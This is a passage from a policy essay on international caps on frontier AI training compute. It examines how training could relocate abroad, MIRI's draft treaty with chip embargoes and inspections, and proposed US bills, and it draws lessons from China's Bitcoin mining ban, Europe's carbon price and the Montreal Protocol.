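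Redwood's argument therefore holds only if a government wants to keep its companies within the cap, because each of the powers it describes leaves the decision to officials. They can grant a licence as well as refuse one, and the president must declare an emergency before IEEPA can block anything. The US government dropped its order against Anthropic within weeks, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the company no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

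Suppose Washington signs the cap and later suspects that China is cheating, or that a South Korean developer is about to exceed the limit. Alder then asks to train a model above the cap in Abu Dhabi. If the cap covers only training on American and Chinese soil, Washington can agree without violating it. If the cap also covers American companies abroad, officials can choose not to investigate. In Redwood's account, presidents would block a company's departure because they want to preserve the American lead in AI. The same desire would give them a reason to tolerate this run.

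Redwood expected a backlash against companies that moved their staff and data centres gradually. It cited a Biden-era requirement that companies keep at least half of their computing in the United States as evidence of the political will to keep computing at home, but acknowledged that the government had since rescinded the requirement. Policy as of November 2026 is more favourable to American companies abroad. The new export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters that meet certain reporting requirements. Under a cap, this exemption would make it easier for American companies to build offshore sites.

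China would face the same temptation but have less freedom to act on it. A Chinese company training abroad would probably want American chips, and even if Beijing approved of the training, Washington could obstruct it by using the November rule's limits on renting those chips to Chinese customers. Beijing has no comparable control over the chips that American companies use, so it would have to trust Washington to restrain those companies. The reports required under the November exemption could help Commerce keep track of American chips in those five countries, but the rule does not give China access to the reports.

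A better-drafted cap could reduce this freedom. It could count a company's offshore training as its home country's, and require each government to refuse licences for forbidden runs and to let the other inspect the records. Officials who wanted to ignore offshore training would then have to break the agreement themselves.

Either government might still allow a training run above the cap if it thought it could hide the run. Suppose it expects the harm from losing the cap to be five times the benefit of a secret run. The run would then be worthwhile only if the chance that it would be discovered and the other side would abandon the cap in response were below 20%. A site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, but someone who found it could not tell from the buildings whether the chips were training a forbidden model or running a permitted one for customers.

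## The case that the two powers must extend the limit to other countries

Inspectors inside a data centre could find out what its chips were doing, but a country outside the cap would have no duty to let them in. Some people therefore think a limit on the United States and China could last only as the core of a wider agreement. Scher and colleagues have drafted such an agreement, with fifteen articles. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to any country, and Scher and colleagues expect the two powers' influence to bring in nearly all the others. Their group, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, has also written an essay on how to handle countries that refuse to sign.

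### What members would agree to

Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the ceiling in Alder's example, and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, since people have already downloaded many of them. Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as guesses. They set the main ceiling below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, to leave some room for better training methods.

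Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, register it and house it in a site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller cluster would be of little use for a forbidden run. Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models. To make sure they were not training new ones, inspectors could rerun samples of the chips' work or limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

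If the United Arab Emirates joined, the run near Abu Dhabi would be illegal there whether Alder stayed in California and rented the site, moved its headquarters to the Emirates or lost the business to a French developer. Each new member therefore rules out one destination for all three ways of moving the training. The rest of the plan deals with countries that stay out.

### What would happen to a country that stayed out

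If the Emirates refused to sign, members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make chips. This would hamper all three ways of moving, because anyone who trains above the ceiling in the Emirates needs a supply of chips.

Only a few companies could provide that supply. American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two South Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for the memory they use. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if China, the United States and their close allies took part, it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to produce the best chips. Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard for Taiwan to sign an agreement. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but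 it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Refusing to sell chips to the Emirates would not disable the ones they already had. The team expects old chips to wear out or become obsolete, but also considers it vital that countries with very large stocks join. Smuggling or a rival chip industry could weaken the embargo too.

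Alder might try to use chips in a member country by remote access. The draft would let customers in non-member countries rent such chips, but inspectors would watch for forbidden training. Members could also ban these rentals.

Alder's staff and investors would face "do-not-assist" rules. Members would promise not to assist prohibited research, for example by funding it, hosting it, teaching it or supplying it with chips. Scher and colleagues had in mind a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. If all three countries were members, each government would have to stop its own part of the work. The rules are mainly meant for companies that relocate, since they still depend on people and money from home. According to the team's essay, researchers should know that they risk arrest even if they move to a non-member country.

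The draft is less clear on that point. It requires each government to stop prohibited research "within its jurisdiction", which might not include an American engineer in Abu Dhabi unless Congress passed a law that applied to Americans abroad. One model for such a law is the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced that January, which would prohibit "United States persons" from advancing AI capabilities inside China. But no law of this kind would bind an Emirati engineer at an Emirati company, so do-not-assist rules would do much less to prevent displacement.

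The team would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, so that non-members would have to offer more to hire them. In the 1990s an international centre did something similar for Soviet nuclear scientists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such a programme affordable.

An Emirati developer with enough chips and local staff could still train above the ceiling. The import ban on AI services targets this kind of displacement, and members could add wider trade restrictions, financial sanctions and visa bans.

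Other measures would give the Emirati government reasons to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and poorer countries would get technical help and have part of their costs covered. Members could also own large clusters under supervision and seek exemptions from the ceiling for uses such as medicine. A government that welcomed Alder would lose all this, along with the supply of chips that the rest of its computing industry depended on. Most governments would probably lose more than they gained, but one that expected to get the world's strongest AI might accept the loss.

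If all of this failed, the draft would let members take increasingly severe measures against a project heading towards superintelligence. They would normally begin with sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could disable the project by force. The member would have to explain publicly why it had acted and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not use the project as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this threat openly would make it a better deterrent.

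### Designs that ask less of other countries

A simpler approach would build the limit into the chips. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes caps on the computation used both to train AI and to run it, with security features in the chips to help enforce them. Because so few companies make AI chips, governments could impose the caps through those companies, and Aguirre leaves broader international agreements for the longer term. A buyer in Abu Dhabi would have to accept the limit to get the chips, even if the United Arab Emirates had signed no agreement.

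This would work against all three ways of moving training, but only for chips that had the features. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand covert tampering by a capable government, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared. Chips sold in the meantime would have no built-in cap.

Another approach would make chip sales depend on the buyer's laws. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws to protect the public. It would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres, or for large-scale training elsewhere, to any country without comparable laws. The bill does not exempt sites that American companies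 own abroad, so Alder could not ship new chips to a site of its own in Abu Dhabi, though it could still rent chips already there.

The bill's conditions go far beyond safety. A country would need laws that provide for government review of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and ensure that new data centres create union jobs and do not raise electricity bills. Few countries are likely to meet that standard soon, so in practice the bill would deny chips to most of the world, including American allies willing to limit training.

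### How quickly a member should be able to leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considered an agreement signed by China and the members of NATO but not by some countries with a much smaller, though real, ability to develop frontier AI. Such an agreement would cover Britain, France and Canada but not India, Japan, South Korea or the Emirates. It would include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but not Taiwan or the South Korean memory makers, so its members would control less of the chip supply than MIRI's coalition. Finke called this scenario pessimistic and thought it likely that every country able to host frontier development would sign.

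Finke's agreement would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and most such clauses require notice. To set the notice period, Finke imagined an outsider, previously far behind, that obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begins to build a data centre. The members should have time to stay ahead of it. Finke assumed that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. According to the Epoch AI figures Finke used, the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site was 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier site took about four. Finke therefore recommended four months' notice.

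If the outsider needs T months to build and a member must give N months' notice before resuming training, the member can resume by the time the outsider starts training only if N is no greater than T. This assumes that the member notices the construction at once and gives notice the same day. If it takes two months to notice, the outsider could get a head start of up to two months. The member could probably make up that delay, because it would already have large data centres.

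A lower ceiling may also require a shorter notice period. Finke warned that build times could be shorter if the agreement restricted smaller sites. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider might need only about 1,000 H100s, which it could install in an existing data centre within weeks, so a four-month notice period would be too long.

Under MIRI's draft, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and must give up its large clusters or make them unusable before it goes. The United States could not leave to race an Emirati project, because it would no longer have the chips to do so. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult, since one departure could lead to others. Finke feared that countries without a legal way out would be more likely to break the agreement.

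Whether members should be able to leave quickly depends on whether they can stop an outsider from training above the cap. If they can, a quick exit mainly makes the cap easier to abandon. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no capable outsider existed. If members cannot stop the outsider, a 12-month notice period could bind them for eight months after it had finished its data centre, and they would probably ignore the notice period.

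### How far the proposed American ban would reach

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that the proposal came amid calls from industry and government for a pause. The bill had not become law by early December.

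Sanders said that the ban should apply "at home and around the world", but the sponsors' summary is vague about how. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, says that "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligence, but it does not mention American companies that train abroad. American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress makes clear that it reaches further, so those words might not cover a run that an American subsidiary carried out entirely in Abu Dhabi. The case against the company would be stronger if its engineers directed the run from California. The bill would also punish attempts to "circumvent" the ban, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and a prosecutor might argue that moving a training run abroad was such an attempt.

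The summary is weaker on chips than the moratorium bill. The bill it describes would commit the United States to pursuing international agreements, coordination with allies and measures "such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The summary does not identify which countries would lose access to chips, or promise access to countries that adopt similar limits. The bill it describes would therefore bind the United States first and leave it to later diplomacy to extend the limit to other countries, including China.

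### Rules made by two governments

Under MIRI's draft, most members would have little say over the rules. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other members could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore their recommendations, and any amendment it adopted would apply to every member. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French university could therefore need approval from Chinese inspectors to train a model with about a hundredth of the computation used to train Motif 3.

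Countries that never signed would have even less say, but they could still face an embargo, sanctions or force. Under international law, a treaty does not normally bind a country that has not accepted it. The draft instead relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the ground that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every country. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed whether it permits force before one happens. A government that doubted the danger would also have little reason to accept the argument.

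Scher and colleagues reply that the two countries lead the world in AI, so no agreement could work without them, and that a small council could update the rules quickly as the technology changed. The council could later admit other countries with power over AI development. Most countries already have no say over what companies train in California or Beijing, although they would share the danger.

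The NPT offers some support, because nearly every country has joined it even though it allows only five members to keep nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft is fairer than the NPT in that its ceiling on training would also apply to the United States and China, but less fair in that the NPT gives all its members a vote on amendments. Giving other members a vote on the ceiling would address part of the objection, though it would also make the ceiling slower to change.

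The Council's rules could also protect a country that one of the two powers favoured. Both powers would have to consent to a surprise inspection in a member country, so the United States could block an inspection in the Emirates if it wanted Alder's training run to continue. China could still gather its own intelligence, but it could not use the agreement to send inspectors.

Sovereignty can also be an argument for a limit. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quoted a supporter of a British ban who told colleagues that a truly sovereign Britain could not allow anyone to develop superintelligent AI there. The speaker wanted Britain to "take back control", which is a reason to pass a British law but not to accept inspectors from Washington and Beijing. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such bans, is also working with legislators in other countries. If enough countries passed their own bans, the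 limit could spread without a joint US–China council, although each country would still want proof that the others were obeying.

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, treats the loss of sovereignty as a practical problem because countries' views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. But Finke expects countries to accept more intrusion if they believe the danger is great, as they did when they agreed to nuclear inspections.

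### The cost of watching everyone else

The cost of monitoring outsiders might deter smaller countries from joining, so the MIRI Technical Governance Team wants the United States and China to do much of the early work. Under the draft, Council members would pay for the central organisation. Chip controls should reduce the number of countries that need close attention.

How long a cluster would take to reach the ceiling depends heavily on how high the ceiling is. Scher and colleagues estimated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and judged how easily governments could find them. Their estimates assume a faster, less precise number format than the earlier H100 examples. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, each cluster would take 100 times as long.

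| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Perhaps quite difficult |

If the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP, monitors could concentrate on clusters of about 10,000 chips or more, which intelligence agencies can probably locate. MIRI's lower ceiling would require monitors to look for clusters of 1,000 chips as well, and perhaps 100, in every country that refused inspections.

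Better training methods would add to the difficulty. If the threefold yearly improvement continued outside the agreement, after four years a cluster about one-eightieth the size could do the same job. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold. They think a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage, but that depends on members keeping their discoveries secret and their researchers at home.

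### How many countries would have to take part

Extending the limit would lose much of the simplicity that made a two-country limit attractive, but it might not require every country to join. The United States and China would need the countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and those that already own large numbers of chips. Training might otherwise move to several of these countries, and each would have bargaining power. South Korea, for example, could ask for a seat on the Council or an exemption for its developers in return for controls on its memory-chip exports.

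Scher and colleagues outline one possible sequence. The United States and China would start by sharing information and setting up secure channels, much like the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. They would then notify each other of large training runs and test ways to verify how chips are used. The ban on training would take effect only as part of the wider international agreement, so it would never bind the two powers alone.

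Waiting for other countries to agree before starting the limit would prevent training from moving to them. But American and Chinese companies would keep training while governments negotiated, and more chips would reach countries that might never sign. A limit on the two countries alone could start sooner and stop the largest programmes first. It would need controls on chip exports from its first day, however, or other countries could build the data centres that the wider agreement was supposed to prevent during the negotiations.

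## What happened when other activities were restricted in only some countries

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for a training cap, because it sent computing hardware abroad. Europe's carbon price shows what happens when equipment is harder to move, and the international treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals shows what happens when members restrict trade with outsiders.

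### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners use specialised computers to guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle. The first to find it adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earns new bitcoins. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate, usually given in exahashes (10¹⁸ guesses) per second.

In January 2021, Bitcoin miners in China had just over half of the world's hashrate, according to fDi Intelligence. On 21 May a committee of China's State Council promised a crackdown, and within a month the four main mining provinces had issued their own orders. Local governments revoked licences, cut off electricity and gave some companies seven days to close, Dialogue Earth reported. The world's hashrate fell by 38% in June.

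Some machines were abroad within days. On 19 June, BIT Mining learned that its data centre in Sichuan would lose power at 9 p.m. that day. Forkast reported that the company soon delivered 320 machines to Kazakhstan and expected them to be running by 27 June. It had announced an investment in a Kazakh data centre the month before, so it had somewhere to put them. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of machines crossing the border and Kazakh mining companies receiving many calls from owners who wanted space. Fourteen large companies moved more than two million machines out of China in the months after the ban, according to a Financial Times count cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia*.

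The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, estimated each country's share of the world's hashrate. The table's 2021 and 2022 figures come from Rauchs (2021), *Geographic shift*; the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022); and, for China in January 2021, fDi Intelligence. The 2026 figures come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* by Philpot (2026) of Luxor, a mining services company. Luxor uses a different method, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

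| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| China | just over 50% (January) | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |

These shares exaggerate how much mining other countries initially gained, because the world total had shrunk. The American hashrate rose 63% between June and August 2021, from 26 to 43 exahashes per second. The world total had almost recovered by late December and set a record in February 2022.

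The ban also made mining more profitable everywhere else. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that the total reward for mining does not depend on how many machines compete for it. If half the machines stopped and the price of Bitcoin stayed the same, each remaining machine would earn about twice as much. Miners outside China therefore had a reason to buy more machines even if no Chinese company moved. This is the same process as displacement in AI training.

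Kazakhstan could not keep many of the Bitcoin miners it attracted. Electricity shortages forced the mining company Xive to close a site there in November 2021 (McGregor, 2021, *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*). BitFuFu shipped 80,000 machines from China to Kazakhstan, then decided to relocate to North America, according to Forkast. The Kazakh government also raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered miners.

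### How much of the mining moved

Some of the recovery in the world's hashrate would have happened without the ban, since American mining was already expanding quickly, so the recovery does not mean that the leakage rate was 100%. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) uses electricity data to separate the effect of the ban from other changes. It compares Chinese provinces and American states that had large mining industries with those that did not, before and after May 2021.

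Monthly electricity use fell by an estimated 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each of four Chinese mining provinces and rose by an estimated 419 in each of five American mining states. The total rise of 2,095 gigawatt-hours was 31% of the total fall of 6,768, and this share is the leakage rate. For electricity generated from fossil fuels, the rate was 37%.

The true leakage rate could be higher. When George and colleagues analysed China separately, they found a smaller fall of 4,679 gigawatt-hours, while their separate estimate for the United States hardly differed from the joint one. Those two results would give a leakage rate of about 44%. Their calculation also leaves out countries such as Kazakhstan. They found no significant rise in electricity use in mining countries other than the United States, but that is hard to reconcile with the truckloads of machines that went to Kazakhstan. Electricity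 is also an imperfect measure of computation, because newer machines make more guesses with the same power.

### How the Cambridge centre located miners

Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power, or hashrate, and share the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that a few pools added up their members' hashrate by country, using the internet address each miner connected from. The centre then assumed that all other miners were spread across countries in the same way.

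This method could mislead because the participating pools covered only 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, and most had once had their headquarters in China. Miners could also hide their location with a virtual private network or other proxy, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. In August 2021, Germany and Ireland together appeared to have about 9% of the world's hashrate, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either country.

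China's measured share was zero in July and August 2021 and 22% in September. The centre doubted that miners could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month. It thought many had probably never stopped, but had used foreign proxies during the summer and switched to local ones when they felt safer. If so, some of the mining that seemed to have moved abroad that summer was still in China.

Other evidence confirms that a large part of the move was real. Anyone can estimate the total hashrate without knowing where the machines are, so the 38% fall in June could not have come from proxies. George and colleagues found that American imports of mining machines grew 58% more than imports of similar products after the ban. *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, used Chinese customs records to track mining hardware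 around the world and reached results broadly similar to Cambridge's. Customs records are harder to fake than internet addresses, but they do not show how many machines stayed in China or where buyers later resold the exported ones.

Bitcoin mining has continued in China despite the ban. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), citing Reuters, attributes its return to cheap electricity and surplus data centre capacity in provinces such as Xinjiang. Philpot put China's hashrate in mid-2026 at 115 exahashes per second. The Cambridge figures imply about 75 in January 2021, so miners in China may now do more computation than before the ban, though on far more efficient machines. The leakage rate counts only activity outside the restricted country, so it would not include training that continued inside the United States or China in violation of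 a cap.

### What happened to factories under Europe's carbon price

The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, requires power stations and many factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A German steelmaker therefore has a cost that a competitor outside Europe may not. Economists expected this difference to push some production out of Europe.

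Economists first estimated leakage with models of the world economy. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion compared 25 such studies in 2014. Most estimates were between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%, if the countries with a carbon price did not also tax the carbon in imports. In a 2005 model, the economist Mustafa Babiker found leakage of 130% in a scenario where large producers had a big cost advantage over small ones and customers did not care where a product came from. Both assumptions fit AI models better than most heavy industry.

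Economists who later studied what companies actually did found less movement than these models suggest. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used emissions data from 2007 to 2014 to study companies that could shift work between their own sites in different countries. It found no evidence that these companies had moved emissions out of Europe.

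Later work is less reassuring. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, found that the European system had led companies to move some investment abroad, while studies of trade in goods had conflicting results. *EU ETS and carbon leakage*, a working paper from the Finnish research institute ETLA, found that imports into the participating countries had grown in value and become more carbon-intensive.

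Several things explain the gap between the models and the later studies. The models usually assumed that companies would pay a substantial carbon price, but the price fell from nearly €30 a tonne in 2008 to below €5 in 2013, and the EU gave many free permits to industries that might otherwise leave. Steel and cement plants also last for decades, so a company might keep its German plant running but build the next one in Turkey. Data that end in 2014 would leave out much of that shift.

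The models also included leakage through fuel prices. If Europe burns less coal and gas, the world price of these fuels falls, and people elsewhere burn more. This can happen without any company moving, and studies that compare companies cannot easily detect it.

A training cap could have a similar effect by lowering the price of chips. If American and Chinese companies bought fewer chips, Nvidia might sell more to other countries at a lower price. A developer in Seoul could then afford a larger training run. The effect would be small if the American and Chinese companies still wanted as many chips as before, to run their existing models.

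A carbon price of €5 a tonne gave companies little reason to leave Europe, so the low leakage there is only weak evidence that AI training would not move to other countries.

### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone layer. A country that did not join could have benefited from the layer's recovery while its factories took over the business that members gave up.

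Article 4 of the treaty removed much of that advantage. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and, after an amendment, stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also had to stop importing certain products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A country that obeyed the limits without joining could still trade with members.

Under this rule, a country does better by joining when:

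s × T > C + G

T is what the country would lose if all its trading partners applied the trade restrictions, and s is members' share of its trade. C is the cost of giving up CFCs, and G is the profit the country could make as an outsider from business that members abandon. If T is $6 billion, C is $2 billion and G is $1 billion, the country should join once members account for more than half of its trade. Each new member raises s for everyone still outside. Without the trade restrictions, new members would only raise G, because the remaining outsiders would have fewer competitors.

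The treaty could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the trade restrictions would be a serious threat from the beginning.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions were essential to the treaty's success. In his account, other countries believed that members would cut off trade with outsiders because doing so would keep members' own industries from losing business to them. Members rarely had to cut off trade, because nearly every country joined.

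Barrett also credited the payments that helped poorer countries replace CFCs. The treaty's members agreed to set up a fund for this in 1990, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. The money, the trade threat and better substitutes for CFCs all arrived within a few years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The United States had good reason to act even if others did not, because it expected the health benefits to be far greater than the cost.

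MIRI's draft agreement relies on similar measures: a chip embargo and a ban on imported AI services. A two-country cap with these measures would threaten other countries less than the Montreal Protocol did, since many countries do less than half of their trade with the United States and China combined. The embargo might make up for this, because losing access to chips would hurt a country that wants to train frontier models more than its overall trade figures suggest.

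Import bans are also hard to enforce when inspectors cannot tell how a product was made. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because inspectors could not reliably tell whether a circuit board had been made with CFCs. Similarly, the United States could stop an Emirati company from selling access to a forbidden model, but would struggle to identify a medicine or a piece of software designed with the model.

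Violations of a limit on AI training would also be harder to detect. In 2018, atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Scientists in another country could not detect AI training by measuring the air.

### How frontier training compares

The table compares these cases with frontier training on the features most likely to affect leakage.

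| Feature | Bitcoin mining | European carbon price | Montreal Protocol | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the equipment move? | Easily, by truck | Hardly | Not easily, but CFCs themselves can | Chips can, but large sites take months to build |
| Are there few suppliers? | Yes, almost all in China | No | Fairly few chemical companies | Yes |
| How large is the gain from moving? | Large, since the machines were useless at home | Small at early prices | Small once members restricted trade | Possibly very large |
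| Did governments pursue those who left? | No | Not in the years studied | Yes, through trade | Depends on the cap |

Leakage should be lower for frontier training than for Bitcoin mining, at least at first, because the equipment is harder to move. Miners often kept their machines in shipping containers, and a single container could earn money wherever it had electricity. George and colleagues point out that AI data centres need more fixed equipment, such as advanced cooling and fibre-optic connections. But they also note that cloud companies can easily send AI work to data centres in other countries, so a developer might move its training without moving any chips.

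AI chips also have more uses than Bitcoin machines, which can do little except mine. Many miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, owned more flexible hardware in the form of general-purpose graphics chips. When Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, some of them switched to other currencies the same day. George and colleagues estimated that this offset roughly 30% of the reduction in computing, but warned that figures for different currencies are not strictly comparable.

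Under a cap, owners of AI chips in the United States and China could similarly use them to run permitted models, so they would have less reason to send the chips abroad than the Bitcoin miners did. That should reduce leakage, but the chips would remain available for secret training at home.

Having few suppliers reduces leakage only if governments restrict what those suppliers export. Komaromi and colleagues note that all the major producers of Bitcoin mining chips are in mainland China. Beijing could have tried to stop machines from leaving, but Chinese exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose by 30% relative to similar products after the mining ban. Washington and Beijing could reduce leakage well below the Bitcoin figure, but only if they restricted chip exports when the cap began.

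Developers would, however, have more to gain from moving than bitcoin miners did. A miner earns the same bitcoins in Texas as in Sichuan, but a developer that escaped a training cap could gain an advantage over rivals still bound by it. It would therefore have reason to accept higher costs and greater legal risks than any miner did. Companies had no comparable gain from leaving under Europe's carbon price or the Montreal Protocol.

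The government's attitude to those who leave may matter as much as any of this. Beijing wanted Bitcoin mining out of China and had little reason to care where it went. It treated Manus very differently. A government that signed a cap to prevent a dangerous model would care a great deal where its companies trained, so leakage should be lower than in the Bitcoin case, as long as the government stayed committed to the cap.

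The comparison is weakest on scale. Millions of machines mine Bitcoin, so a third of the work can move while the rest stays or stops, whereas frontier training consists of a small number of very large runs. If developers would otherwise do five runs above the cap each year, and the cap stopped all five at home, one extra run abroad would make the leakage rate 20%, measured by number of runs. The rate could stay at zero for several years while someone built a large enough site, then reach 20% with a single run.

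## Whether the Gulf, India, the United Kingdom and others could host frontier training

How soon anyone could train above the ceiling in a third country depends on which computers are already running there. Published rankings can badly exaggerate that capacity. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by TRG Datacenters, which sells data-centre space, credited the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million H100-equivalents and China with only 400,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, a unit for comparing stocks of different chips. The Emirati figure must include sites that existed only as plans. Epoch AI, which checks large sites against satellite images and building permits, ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the world's most powerful AI data centre, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

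*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the United States' share of the world's high-performance AI computing at about 75% in 2025 and the European Union's at less than 5%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China around 11%, and forecasts that all the countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have about 11% by the end of the decade. Because the total is very large, even that small share could be enough for a single forbidden training run.

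### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹

Dividing the size of a run by this number gives how many chips it needs. The prices below leave out buildings and electricity. They use a figure from Scher and colleagues, who put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025.

| Size of run | Chips needed for 90 days | Rough cost of the chips |
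|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | $10 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | $100 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | $1 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 160,000 | $5 billion |

A large university could afford a training run that exceeds a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a government or a very rich company could afford one that exceeds 5 × 10²⁶. Even the smaller runs in the table require substantial resources. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a near-frontier model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,600 chips could do in 90 days.

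The largest runs are at least as big as the last row. Developers rarely publish the figures, but Epoch AI estimated that xAI, the forerunner of SpaceXAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Colossus 2 could do nine times that much computation in 90 days if it did nothing else. The largest runs of late 2026 may therefore exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, although nobody outside the companies can be sure.

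### What is running in the Gulf

The biggest project outside the United States and China is in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (May 2025) announced a five-gigawatt campus that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build with American partners. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI.

None of the Stargate UAE site was running in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to open in December with 200 megawatts of power and about 253,000 H100-equivalents. It expected the full gigawatt, with about two million H100-equivalents, around January 2028. These dates are uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site was a year old. It judged the buildings' progress partly by comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which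 was more than a year late.

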